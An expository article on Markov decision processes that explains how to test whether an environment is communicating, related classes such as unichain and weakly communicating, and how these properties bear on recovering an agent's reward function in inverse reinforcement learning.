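# Communicating Markov decision processes and the recovery of rewards from behaviour

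## Environments, rewards and observed choices

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices in a world where each choice affects what happens next. Ordinarily, a designer specifies the agent's goal as a reward function, and a computer works out the best way to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer instead watches an agent behave and tries to infer its reward function. How much the observer can learn depends on how the agent chooses and on how the states of its world connect. An MDP is *communicating* if some policy, or rule for choosing actions, leads from every state to every other. In some settings, an observer learns more from an agent that can reach every state, but this is not true in general.

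### The parts of a decision process

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, T(s'|s,a) give the chance that the agent moves to state s' after taking action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward r(s,a) is a number that the agent receives for taking action a in state s. In many applications it depends only on the state and is written r(s). An MDP without its reward function is called an environment.

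A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. An agent that follows a policy collects a stream of rewards, and its return is the discounted sum

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. Its companion Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy after that:

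Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over next states s'.

This equation shows most of what makes the inverse problem difficult. The agent compares actions by Q, which combines the immediate reward with the value of the state that follows, and an observer who sees only the chosen action has to separate the two. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes this as the fundamental challenge of the field.

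### Strictly optimal and soft-optimal agents

A strictly optimal agent takes only actions with the highest Q, so V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) available in s. Unless actions tie, the agent always takes the same action in a given state. Real records of behaviour rarely look like this. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different people in the same observed state typically make different choices, which a model of pure maximisation cannot explain.

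A soft-optimal agent maximises its return plus a bonus for entropy. The entropy of a policy in state s is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. A coefficient λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. The value function then becomes

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summed over actions a,

and the agent chooses according to

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

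where Q and V now include the entropy bonuses still to come. Every action has some positive probability, and better actions have more.

Suppose a state offers two actions with Q values of 10 and 9, and λ = 1. Then V = log(e¹⁰ + e⁹), or about 10.31, which exceeds both Q values because it includes the bonus for mixing. The agent takes the better action with probability exp(−0.31), or 73%, and the worse one with probability exp(−1.31), or 27%. With λ = 5, these probabilities are 55% and 45%, and with λ = 0.1 the agent takes the better action more than 99.99% of the time. As λ approaches zero, the agent's behaviour approaches optimal.

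An observer who knows λ can calculate the gap between the two Q values from the choice frequencies. Here the gap is about 1, the logarithm of 0.73/0.27. Q values of 110 and 109 would have produced the same split. Rawat and Rust show that choice frequencies can be used to recover only differences in Q between actions in the same state, not its level. Doubling λ along with every reward also does not change the split, so an observer who does not know λ can at best learn the rewards as multiples of λ.

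Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason for an agent to value entropy for its own sake, but economists reach the same formula by another route. In their models of dynamic discrete choice, each action's payoff receives a random shock in every period. The agent sees the shocks and picks the best action, but the observer does not see them, so the choices look random. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities follow exactly the soft-optimal rule. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching scales the two models imply the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour, so no amount of data on states and actions could tell the models apart. This makes the soft-optimal agent easier to accept, since it need not have any taste for randomness.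 The Gumbel shape and the independence of the shocks are still strong assumptions, and Rawat and Rust acknowledge that they are used largely because they make computation easier.

### The inverse problem and its history

The inverse problem is to find which reward functions an agent could be optimising, given the environment and either the agent's policy or a record of its states and actions. In an early version from control engineering, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost function that the controller minimises. Engineers came to call this inverse optimal control, a name that Bagnell (2015) still prefers. He objects to "inverse reinforcement learning" on the grounds that the environment's dynamics are unknown in reinforcement learning, whereas work on the inverse problem typically treats them as known.

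Economists separately developed ways to infer preferences from behaviour. In 1973 Daniel McFadden inferred preferences from one-off choices, and in 1987 John Rust extended the approach to sequences of choices, applying it to the replacement of bus engines. Economists mainly wanted to predict behaviour under conditions not yet observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past records alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences and computed how they would respond to other rates.

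Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998 under its present name, inverse reinforcement learning. According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022), Russell's observer has a record of the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information reaching the agent, and a model of the environment. The varying circumstances deserve more attention than they usually get, because much of the later theory assumes a single environment, and a good part of the ambiguity in that theory comes from this assumption.

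Russell offered no algorithm, but he and Andrew Ng supplied three in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Two are for an observer who knows the whole policy, and the third is for an observer who has a finite set of trajectories. They called the main obstacle degeneracy, meaning that the same observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. To choose among these, they picked the reward under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it isn't evidence that the agent has that reward.

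An observer who only wanted to imitate the agent could copy its policy and ignore rewards. One reason to recover the reward is that people find rewards hard to write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note that even inserting a peg into a hole, guided by camera images, needs a non-trivial reward function. The other reason, according to Adams and colleagues, is that a copied policy may stop being optimal when the dynamics change, whereas a learned reward can be optimised again in the new environment. Rawat and Rust describe a very large application, a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

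The argument from transfer applies to the agent's actual reward, but not to every reward that fits its behaviour, because two reward functions can produce identical behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. Rawat and Rust imagine an autonomous vehicle whose designers infer a reward from city driving without separating preferences from dynamics. The vehicle may drive well in the city but badly in the countryside, just as it might with a copied policy.

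### Why a zero reward fits some agents and not others

Degeneracy is extreme when the agent is strictly optimal. If the reward is zero for every state and action, every policy has a return of zero, so whatever the agent did was optimal. Any other constant reward also makes every policy optimal.

Requiring the observed action to be the only optimal one does not help much in recovering the reward. The observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent did in each state and 0 to everything else, which makes the observed policy uniquely optimal. Cao and colleagues describe a version in which the positive reward may differ between states, but this version can fail. If the reward is 1,000 in one state and 0.001 in another, an agent in the second state may do better by giving up the small reward and moving to the first. With equal rewards, the construction works for any deterministic behaviour,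 but it only restates what the agent did.

A soft-optimal agent, by contrast, still has an entropy bonus to maximise when the reward is zero, and exactly one policy maximises it. If every state offers the same number of actions, that policy chooses among them uniformly. An observer who sees a 73 to 27 split in such an environment can therefore rule out a zero reward, along with every other constant reward, since adding the same number to all rewards never changes the policy. This is the main reason theorists of reward recovery favour soft-optimal agents. The reward is still not unique, because an observer cannot detect potential shaping, a family of changes that shift reward between the present and the future without affecting behaviour.

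### A world with three states

An example environment has three states, A, B and C, and deterministic transitions. From A, the agent can go to B or C. From B, it can only go to A, and from C, it can only go to B.

| Current state | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| A | B or C |
| B | A |
| C | B |

The agent can get from any state to any other, so the environment is communicating. But the agent has a choice only in A. In B and C it takes the one available action whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing there about its preferences. The only thing that can vary in its policy is the probability that it goes from A to B. In effect, the agent chooses between a short loop, from A to B and back, and a longer one that passes through C on the way.

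Suppose the rewards depend only on the state, so that there are three unknowns: r(A), r(B) and r(C). For a strictly optimal agent, going to C means spending one step there and then arriving at B a step late. The detour is worth it only if C pays more than the agent would get per step, on a discounted average, from going round the short loop. The agent therefore always goes to B if

r(C) < (γ r(A) + r(B)) / (1 + γ),

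and always to C if the inequality points the other way. At γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is about 0.47 r(A) + 0.53 r(B). An observer who watches the agent go to B a million times learns that this inequality holds (or, at the limit, that the two sides are equal) and nothing more. Rewards of 3, 0 and 1 for A, B and C satisfy it, and so do rewards of 0, 5 and 1, although the first agent prizes A and the second prizes B.

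With a soft-optimal agent, the observer gets a percentage for each choice instead of a yes or no. Zero reward again gives a definite prediction, which the formulas of Cao and colleagues put at about 56% for B and 44% for C when γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The agent favours B because it can earn an entropy bonus only in A, and the route through B returns it to A sooner. An even split would therefore mean that C's reward is somewhat higher than the weighted average of A's and B's, not that the agent is indifferent.

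Still, one percentage gives only one equation for three unknown rewards, which leaves two degrees of freedom. One is the freedom to add a constant to all three rewards, which few observers would mind. The other is a real ambiguity about what the agent wants, and it remains even with unlimited data and a perfectly communicating environment.

An observer who hopes to do better should first decide whether to recover the rewards themselves, the rewards up to a constant, or only enough to predict behaviour elsewhere. The observer should then test the transitions to find out which states the agent can reach and by what routes, and compute what would remain ambiguous in that environment even if the whole policy were known. If too much remains ambiguous, the observer can give the agent a deadline, so that its choices change as time runs out, or watch the same agent in other environments. Collecting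 data comes last, because more observations of the choice at A make the estimated percentage more precise but cannot determine three rewards from it.

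## Testing whether an environment is communicating

An environment is communicating if, for every ordered pair of states s and s', some policy reaches s' from s with positive probability. Both directions must be checked because it may be possible to get from s to s' but not back. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) describes the property as a guarantee that an agent can recover after taking a wrong action. The definition doesn't involve rewards, so an observer who knows the dynamics can test for the property before learning anything about the agent's rewards.

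The idea comes from *Optimal decision procedures for finite Markov chains. Part II* (Bather, 1973). Bather studied a controller who chooses the transition probabilities in each state from a range of options and wants to minimise the average cost over an infinite future. He proved that an optimal policy exists if the controller can get from any state to any other with positive probability by choosing a suitable policy. Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994) presented communicating environments alongside several related classes, and much of the later literature takes its terms from the book.

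### Three equivalent definitions

Different authors define the property differently. Feinberg and Yang, in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes* (2008), ask for a deterministic policy for each pair of states, and allow a different policy for each pair. Iki, Horiguchi and Kurano, in *A structured pattern matrix algorithm for multichain Markov decision processes* (2005), ask for a single randomised policy under which the agent can get from any state to any other. A Markov chain with this feature is irreducible. For a computer test, a definition in terms of a graph is more convenient. The following statements are equivalent:

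1. For every ordered pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other with positive probability.
2. If we draw an arrow from s to s' whenever some action a has T(s'|s,a) > 0, the graph is strongly connected, meaning that the arrows lead from any state to any other.
3. A policy that gives every action positive probability produces an irreducible Markov chain.

To see why, suppose that a policy reaches s' from s with positive probability. It must follow some sequence of arrows in the graph from s to s'. If such a policy exists for every pair of states, the graph is strongly connected. In a strongly connected graph, a policy that takes every action with positive probability also follows each arrow with positive probability. Its chance of following a whole route is the product of these positive probabilities, so every state can be reached from every other and the policy's Markov chain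 is irreducible. A policy with an irreducible chain eventually reaches every state from every other, so this one policy works for every pair.

Requiring policies to be deterministic does not change whether one state can be reached from another. A shortest route never visits a state twice, so a deterministic policy can assign to each state on the route the action needed there.

"Some policy" can be any policy, not necessarily the one the agent follows. In the three-state world of the previous section, a strictly optimal agent that prefers the short loop moves between A and B forever and never visits C, even though the environment is communicating. A soft-optimal agent takes every action with positive probability, so in a communicating environment its own chain is irreducible. The agent may still take a very long time to reach some states, which is a problem when the observer has to collect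 data.

### Related classes of environment

Once the agent's policy is fixed, the environment becomes an ordinary Markov chain. A state is recurrent in that chain if the agent is certain to return to it, and transient if the agent eventually leaves it for good. A recurrent class is a group of recurrent states that can all reach one another and that the agent never leaves. Gong (2024), in *ISyE 6664*, a set of lecture notes that follows Puterman's book, classifies environments by the chains that their policies produce:

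- In a recurrent environment, which some authors call ergodic, every deterministic policy gives an irreducible chain.
- In a unichain environment, every deterministic policy gives exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states.
- In a multichain environment, at least one deterministic policy gives two or more recurrent classes.
- In a weakly communicating environment, the states can all reach one another, apart from some that are transient under every policy.

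Two states, X and Y, are enough to illustrate all of these. The last four rows of the table are Gong's examples.

| Options in X | Options in Y | Recurrent | Unichain | Communicating | Weakly communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to Y | go to X | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| go to Y | go to X, or stay | no | yes | yes | yes |
| go to Y, or stay | go to X, or stay | no | no | yes | yes |
| go to Y, or toss a coin between going and staying | stay | no | yes | no | yes |
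| go to Y, or stay | stay | no | no | no | no |

A communicating environment need not be unichain. If the agent can stay or go in both states, it can always get from one to the other, but the policy of always staying has two recurrent classes, X alone and Y alone. The coin-toss example is unichain but not communicating. The agent ends up in Y under every policy, so each policy has only one recurrent class, but the agent can never return to X. The three-state world is both communicating and unichain, since either loop passes through A and B. It isn't recurrent, because C is transient when the agent keeps to the short loop.

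Every unichain environment and every communicating environment is also weakly communicating. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, argues that weakly communicating is the natural condition to impose when an agent cares about its long-run average. The best achievable average is the same from every starting state if the condition holds, but depends on the starting state for a non-negligible range of costs if it fails. According to *An improved algorithm for solving communicating average reward Markov decision processes* (1991), at least one optimal policy in a communicating environment has a single recurrent class, even if the environment is multichain. That class may leave out many states.

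### Running the test

The graph definition leads directly to a procedure:

1. Make a node for each state.
2. For each state and action, draw an arrow to every next state that has positive probability.
3. Divide the graph into strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of states that can all reach one another. If there is only one component, the environment is communicating.

According to Feinberg and Yang, building the graph takes on the order of A × N operations, where A is the number of state-action pairs and N is the number of states. Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm then finds the components in time proportional to the number of states plus the number of arrows. If the observer only needs a yes or no, a simpler method is to pick any state, check that the arrows lead from it to all the others, then reverse every arrow and check again. If both checks succeed, every state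 can reach every other through the chosen one.

In the three-state world, the arrows from A to C, from C to B and from B to A form a cycle through all the states. The states therefore belong to one component, so the world is communicating.

The next example is a four-by-four grid in which the agent can move one cell in any of four directions, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. A wall separates the left half from the right, except for a door that opens only from the left. Each half is a component of eight cells, and no arrow leads back through the door, so the environment is not communicating. For 64 of the 240 ordered pairs of distinct cells, no policy leads from the first cell to the second. The environment is not weakly communicating either, because an agent can choose to stay in the left half forever.

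If we remove the wall and make one corner an absorbing goal, which no action leaves, the other 15 cells form one component and the goal forms another. Any task that ends at a goal also has more than one component if the model represents the ending as an absorbing state and there is at least one other state.

Whether this last grid is weakly communicating depends on details that do not appear in the graph. If moves always succeed, the grid is not weakly communicating, because an agent can avoid the goal forever by walking into a wall. If instead one move in ten slips in a random direction, every policy eventually reaches the goal, so all the other cells are transient and the environment is both weakly communicating and unichain. The graph is the same in both cases, since the agent could already choose to move in each of the directions it might slip.

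To test for weak communication, the observer therefore has to track which arrows belong to the same action. Iki and colleagues describe an elimination procedure. The observer first sets aside the components that no arrow leaves, and treats the remaining states as a group. The observer then deletes every action that could lead out of the group, deletes every state with no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing more can be deleted. If no states survive, every policy eventually leaves the original group for good, and the environment is weakly communicating provided that only one component was set aside.

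In the example with eight states, the agent cannot leave the component made up of states 3, 6 and 8, or the one made up of states 2 and 4. Because there are two such components, the environment is not weakly communicating. From the remaining group of states 1, 5 and 7, the procedure eliminates state 1 because each of its actions may lead out of the group. It keeps states 5 and 7 because the agent can move between them indefinitely, although it also has actions that leave them.

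### Why the unichain test is harder

An observer can show that an environment is communicating by finding just one route from each state to every other. The unichain property, however, must hold for every deterministic policy, and an environment with ten states and four actions in each has about a million of these policies.

The graph of possible moves between states is not enough to determine whether an environment is unichain. Feinberg and Yang give two communicating environments with the same graph, each with four states and three actions per state. In the first, each action leads with certainty to a different one of the other three states. A policy can move back and forth between states 1 and 2 and between states 3 and 4, which gives it two recurrent classes, so the environment is not unichain. In the second, each action leads to two of the other three states with equal probability. Every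 recurrent class then contains at least three of the four states, so no policy can have two recurrent classes and the environment is unichain.

Tsitsiklis proved that the unichain test is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. His proof reduces 3SAT to the unichain test. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with three alternatives. The environment in the reduction has two hubs, a and b, and a "true" state and a "false" state for each variable. In each true or false state, the policy chooses which hub to go to next.

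To keep the hubs in separate recurrent classes, the policy must send one of each variable's two states back to a and the other back to b. Each trip from a may also pass through a randomly chosen clause, where the policy must pick an alternative that leads back to a. The policy can do this for every clause only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses. A fast test for two recurrent classes would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

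Many practical cases are easier. If all transitions are deterministic, the environment is multichain exactly when its graph has two cycles with no state in common, and a polynomial-time algorithm can check this. Feinberg and Yang give a polynomial-time test for environments with a state that either is recurrent under every policy or has an action that keeps the agent there forever. In the grid with a goal, the test is whether the agent can avoid the goal indefinitely.

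### Diameter and rare transitions

The graph test treats a transition with probability one in a million the same as a certain one. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter, which takes the probabilities into account. Let L(s→e) be the expected number of steps from s to e under the policy that minimises this number. The diameter D is the largest L(s→e) over all pairs of different states.

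*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) notes that the diameter is finite if and only if the environment is communicating. If no policy leads from s to e, the expected time from s to e is infinite, and so is the diameter. If the environment is communicating, an agent can head for any target e by taking, in each state, an action that lies on a shortest route to e. For some p > 0, it has probability at least p of arriving within N steps from every state. If it fails, it can try again from wherever it is, so the expected time is at most N/p.

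Comparing all policies would be slow, but *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives a practical method. For each target e, the shortest times satisfy

L(s→e) = 1 + min over actions a of Σ T(s'|s,a) L(s'→e), summed over next states s' other than e.

This is an ordinary decision problem in which the agent receives a penalty of 1 per step until it arrives, with no discounting. Solving it once for each target and taking the largest total penalty gives the diameter. In the three-state world, the longest trips are from B to C and from C to A, which take two steps each, so D = 2. In the four-by-four grid without a door or an absorbing goal, D = 6, the distance between opposite corners.

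If a communicating environment has a large diameter, an agent may not be able to travel between some states in the time available. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) uses an environment with states x and y, where each attempt to cross from x to y succeeds with probability ε. The diameter is 1/ε, so at ε = 0.001 the agent needs 1,000 attempts on average. At ε = 0 the environment is no longer communicating.

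If 1,000 attempts to cross from x to y all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on ε is still about 0.003. An observer who has to estimate the dynamics from data therefore cannot tell whether the arrow from x to y exists, and the result of the graph test depends on it. Knowledge of how the environment works, such as the rules of a game or the physics of a machine, is often more useful for identifying missing arrows than more data.

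### What unreachable states do to a learner

Designers often include states that the agent can never reach. Fruit and colleagues give the example of Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A picture of the wall with a hole in its middle looks like a valid state, but a player who starts with a solid wall cannot produce it. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car builds up speed to climb a hill, designers usually include every combination of position and velocity. The car can reach the leftmost position only while moving left or standing still, so it can never be there and moving right. In a standard taxi problem, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable.

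Unreachable states can make a learning algorithm fail. UCRL, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, assumes that a state it has never visited offers the highest possible reward, and searches for a way there. If the state is unreachable, UCRL never stops searching. Fruit and colleagues measured UCRL's regret, the reward it loses compared with an optimal policy, in the taxi problem with its unreachable states. The regret grew in proportion to time, so UCRL never settled on good behaviour.

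TUCRL stops considering a transition to an unvisited state once it has tried the action often enough without reaching that state. The number of tries required grows with the square root of elapsed time, and is about 100 after a million steps in an environment with 100 state-action pairs. TUCRL learned the taxi problem despite the unreachable states, and its regret grows only with the square root of time. With those states removed, TUCRL and UCRL performed similarly.

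In communicating environments, UCRL's regret eventually grows only logarithmically. Fruit and colleagues proved that no algorithm can match this in weakly communicating environments without first going through an exponentially long period of heavy losses. Their proof uses the states x and y, where staying in x gives a moderate reward and y gives a larger one. If crossing is impossible, a learner should soon give up trying, but a learner that gives up soon will miss the better state whenever ε is small but positive.

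These results are about agents that learn an environment by acting in it. Having unreachable states in its model does not harm an agent that already knows the dynamics. The results matter to an observer mainly when the agent is still learning, because some of its behaviour may then be a search for states it cannot reach rather than a sign of what it values.

### Repairing an environment

The simplest fix is to delete unreachable states. The observer starts from the agent's possible initial states, follows the arrows, and keeps only the states they lead to. This does not change the agent's decision problem, because its values in the remaining states do not depend on the deleted ones. The observer then has to run the test again. If the agent starts to the right of the one-way door, the environment now passes, because only the right half remains and that half is communicating, but if the agent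 starts on the left, both halves remain and the environment still fails.

In a weakly communicating environment, the observer can also delete the states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Deleting them doesn't change the agent's choices elsewhere, because no action in the remaining states leads back to them. But the observer loses whatever the agent's choices in the deleted states could have revealed.

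Other environments need a more drastic division. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes how to split a multichain environment into transient states and parts that are communicating when the agent may use only some of its actions. In the grid with the one-way door, this means forbidding the agent to leave the left half. But an agent on the left that can use the door compares staying with leaving, so its behaviour there also reflects the rewards on the right. An observer who analyses the left half alone would attribute all of that behaviour to rewards on the left.

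If a task ends at a goal, the usual way to make the environment communicating is to add an action that returns the agent to the start. This works as long as the agent can reach every state from the start and can return from every state where it could otherwise get stuck. Many standard test problems, including Mountain Car and Atari games, already restart this way.

Adding a return action, which takes the agent back to the start, can change what the agent should do. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can reach a near exit in one step or a far exit in three. The near exit gives a reward of 5 and the far exit a reward of 8, and there are no other rewards. If the task ends at the exit, the discounted return is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the near exit and 0.9³ × 8 = 5.83 for the far exit, so an optimal agent goes to the far exit. Now suppose that each exit leads back to the start on the next step. The near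 loop takes two steps and the far loop four, so their discounted returns are 4.5/(1 − 0.9²) = 23.7 and 5.83/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 17.0, and the agent prefers the near exit even though the rewards are the same.

An observer who adds a return action only to make the model communicating can therefore misread the agent. If the agent treats each run as final and chooses the far exit, a model with returns implies that the far exit's reward is at least 2.23 times the near exit's, when the true ratio is 1.6. The return belongs in the model only if it really happens and the agent takes the next run into account.

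Adding an optional return also increases a soft-optimal agent's entropy bonus, because it gives the agent an extra action. In a state with four equally good actions, a fifth that is just as good raises the bonus from λ log 4 to λ log 5, an increase of about 0.22λ. The agent will be slightly more likely to visit states that offer the return, even if it has no reason to go back.

Restarting at random has a more predictable effect. Suppose that at every step the agent returns to the start with probability δ, regardless of its action, and otherwise moves as before. The expected value of the next state is then (1 − δ) times its ordinary value plus δ V(start). The δ V(start) term is the same for every state and action, so it acts like a constant added to all rewards and does not affect the policy. The agent therefore behaves as it would in the original problem with a discount factor of γ(1 − δ).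 With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.855, and the agent in the example still prefers the far exit, by 5.0 to 4.3. An observer can analyse the environment without the restarts, provided that the analysis uses the lower discount factor.

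## Deciding what counts as recovering the reward

Whether an observer can recover a reward depends on how much of it the observer needs. In the three-state world, a soft-optimal agent's choices at A are enough to reproduce its behaviour there, but not to determine r(A), r(B) and r(C), even up to a constant. The observer therefore has to decide before testing whether recovery means reproducing the behaviour or determining the rewards up to a constant.

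### Differences that no environment can reveal

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. They call ambiguity between equivalent rewards representational, because the two are different ways of writing the same incentives. Ambiguity is experimental if the rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one where the observer watched the agent.

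Their example of experimental ambiguity is a grid in which the agent takes a shortest path to a cell x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or the agent may also get a smaller reward at a cell y and pass through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. The observer would need to move some walls to find out which is true.

Amin and Singh proved that, for a strictly optimal agent with a state-only reward, two rewards are equivalent exactly when multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. Adding c to every reward raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), and multiplying the rewards by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so neither operation changes which policy is best. Any other difference between two rewards affects behaviour in at least one environment. To compare rewards, Amin and Singh rescale each one so that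 its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

The constant must apply in every state, including an absorbing state that represents the end of a task. An agent that receives an extra 1 per step only until it reaches the goal has a reason to delay.

Constant rewards need separate treatment because they make every policy optimal. A strictly optimal agent with a constant reward may happen to behave exactly like one with a non-constant reward, in any number of environments. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right reward only when the agent's reward is not constant. This exception matters little in practice, since people rarely study an agent they believe is indifferent to everything.

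Amin and Singh compare rescaling a reward to switching from dollars to cents, a comparison that holds only while the unknown reward is the agent's sole incentive. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent maximises the sum of its own reward and a known task reward, so the scale of its own reward matters. An agent will give up a task reward of 1 to be in a state it values 2 more than the alternative, but not if it values that state only 0.5 more. In that setting, equivalent rewards differ only by a constant.

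The entropy bonus plays a similar role for a soft-optimal agent, because the agent weighs its reward against a bonus of known size. In the earlier example, with Q values of 10 and 9 and λ = 1, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. With values of 20 and 18, it would take it 88% of the time. An observer who knows λ can tell these cases apart, so only the constant remains ambiguous, not the scale.

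If the observer assumes λ = 2 when it is really 1, the inferred rewards are twice as large. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong λ never changes how policies rank by expected return under the inferred reward, but that any other error in the model of a soft-optimal agent can change this ranking.

### The rewards that fit one policy

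For a strictly optimal agent with a state-only reward, Ng and Russell described every reward that fits an observed policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Let R be a column of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the agent follows the policy π, and P_a the matrix when it takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

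(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

holds in every row, where I is the identity matrix.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which adds up discounted visits to each state. Multiplying it by R gives the value of every state under the observed policy. Multiplying these values by P_π gives the expected value of the next state if the agent follows the policy, and multiplying them by P_a gives the same quantity if it takes action a once and then returns to the policy. The immediate reward cancels because it doesn't depend on the action. The inequality therefore means that the agent cannot gain from a single deviation, and in an MDP a policy that no single deviation improves is optimal.

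Suppose that the agent in the three-state world always goes from A to B. Its only alternative anywhere is to go from A to C, so the inequality reduces to V(B) − V(C) ≥ 0. At γ = 0.9, the values are

V(B) = 4.74 r(A) + 5.26 r(B)

V(C) = r(C) + 0.9 V(B).

Substituting the second line into the inequality gives 0.1 V(B) ≥ r(C), or

0.47 r(A) + 0.53 r(B) ≥ r(C),

which is the condition that the earlier comparison of the two loops produced.

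If we treat the three rewards as the coordinates of a point, the rewards that fit the behaviour lie on one side of a plane. When every reward is between 0 and 1, they fill exactly half of a cube, because replacing each reward r by 1 − r moves a point from one side of the plane to the other. The constant rewards lie on the plane. In a larger environment, each alternative action in each state adds an inequality, and the rewards that satisfy them all form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Linear programming can find the highest and lowest values that any one reward, or any difference between two rewards, takes in this region.

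Half a cube still contains many rewards that differ only in representation. Rescaling each reward to run from 0 to 1 removes these duplicates:

| Best state (reward 1) | Worst state (reward 0) | Fits the observed policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | always |
| B | C | always |
| A | B | if r(C) is at most 0.47 |
| B | A | if r(C) is at most 0.53 |
| C | A or B | never |

The observer has learned that C is not the agent's favourite state, but not whether the agent prefers A or B.

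In some environments, some policies are optimal only if the reward is constant. Suppose an agent can stay or go in each of two states, X and Y, and always goes. Leaving X is optimal only if Y is worth at least as much as X, and the reverse holds for leaving Y. The two values must therefore be equal, which forces r(X) = r(Y). An observer who sees an agent move back and forth between X and Y can conclude that the agent is indifferent between them, is not strictly optimal, or has a reward that depends on more than the state.

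This check no longer works if the reward may also depend on the action. The observer can then fit any deterministic policy, as before, by rewarding whatever the agent did. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every randomised policy also has a reward that fits it. The shuttling agent, for example, might like moving. The observer should therefore decide in advance what the reward may depend on, because letting it depend on more makes the model harder to refute and leaves more rewards to choose from.

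The inequalities also assume policy observation, in which the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. With trajectory observation, the observer sees only the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there. As Amin and Singh explain, a reward then fits if at least one policy consistent with those observations is optimal under it. The region of fitting rewards is at least as large as before, because the agent's choices in unvisited states no longer constrain it.

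### Whole trajectories and single steps

For agents that make a fixed number of decisions, *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) defines separate targets for recovering which trajectories an agent prefers and which individual steps it values. A model is weakly identifiable if the behaviour determines the total discounted reward of every trajectory, up to a constant shared by all trajectories from the same starting state. It is strongly identifiable if the behaviour determines the reward of every state-action pair, up to one constant shared by all pairs.

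Suppose a soft-optimal agent starts at A in the three-state world and makes two moves, with no discounting and λ = 1. It can go from A to B and back to A, or from A to C and on to B. If it takes the route through C 73% of the time, the log odds are about 1, so that route's total reward is about 1 higher than the other's. The agent would behave the same way whether the extra reward came from entering C or from leaving it, so an observer can't tell which from its behaviour.

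Kim and colleagues proved that soft-optimal behaviour always gives weak identifiability when transitions are deterministic and the agent always starts in the same state. The agent can then choose any trajectory, and it chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of that trajectory's total reward. Strong identifiability needs a long enough run and, when the graph of state-action pairs is strongly connected, the right mix of cycle lengths.

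When transitions are random, even weak identifiability can fail. In a counterexample from the same paper, every action leads to every state with equal probability. One state has a reward 10 higher than the rest, but a soft-optimal agent cannot influence how often it reaches that state, so it chooses uniformly among its actions, just as it would with a constant reward. The environment is communicating, since any state can follow any other, but an observer still cannot use the agent's behaviour to distinguish the two rewards.

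### Matching the target to the use

To judge whether leftover ambiguity matters, Skalse and Abate group rewards both by the behaviour they produce and by the result they lead to in the intended use. The ambiguity is harmless if rewards that produce the same behaviour always lead to the same result.

Imitation in the same environment usually passes this test, even without strong identifiability. Skalse and Abate proved that, for a soft-optimal agent, all rewards that fit its full policy rank the policies in that environment in the same order. An observer who doesn't know the agent's actual reward can therefore optimise any of these rewards, without the entropy bonus, and obtain a policy at least as good for the agent as the one observed.

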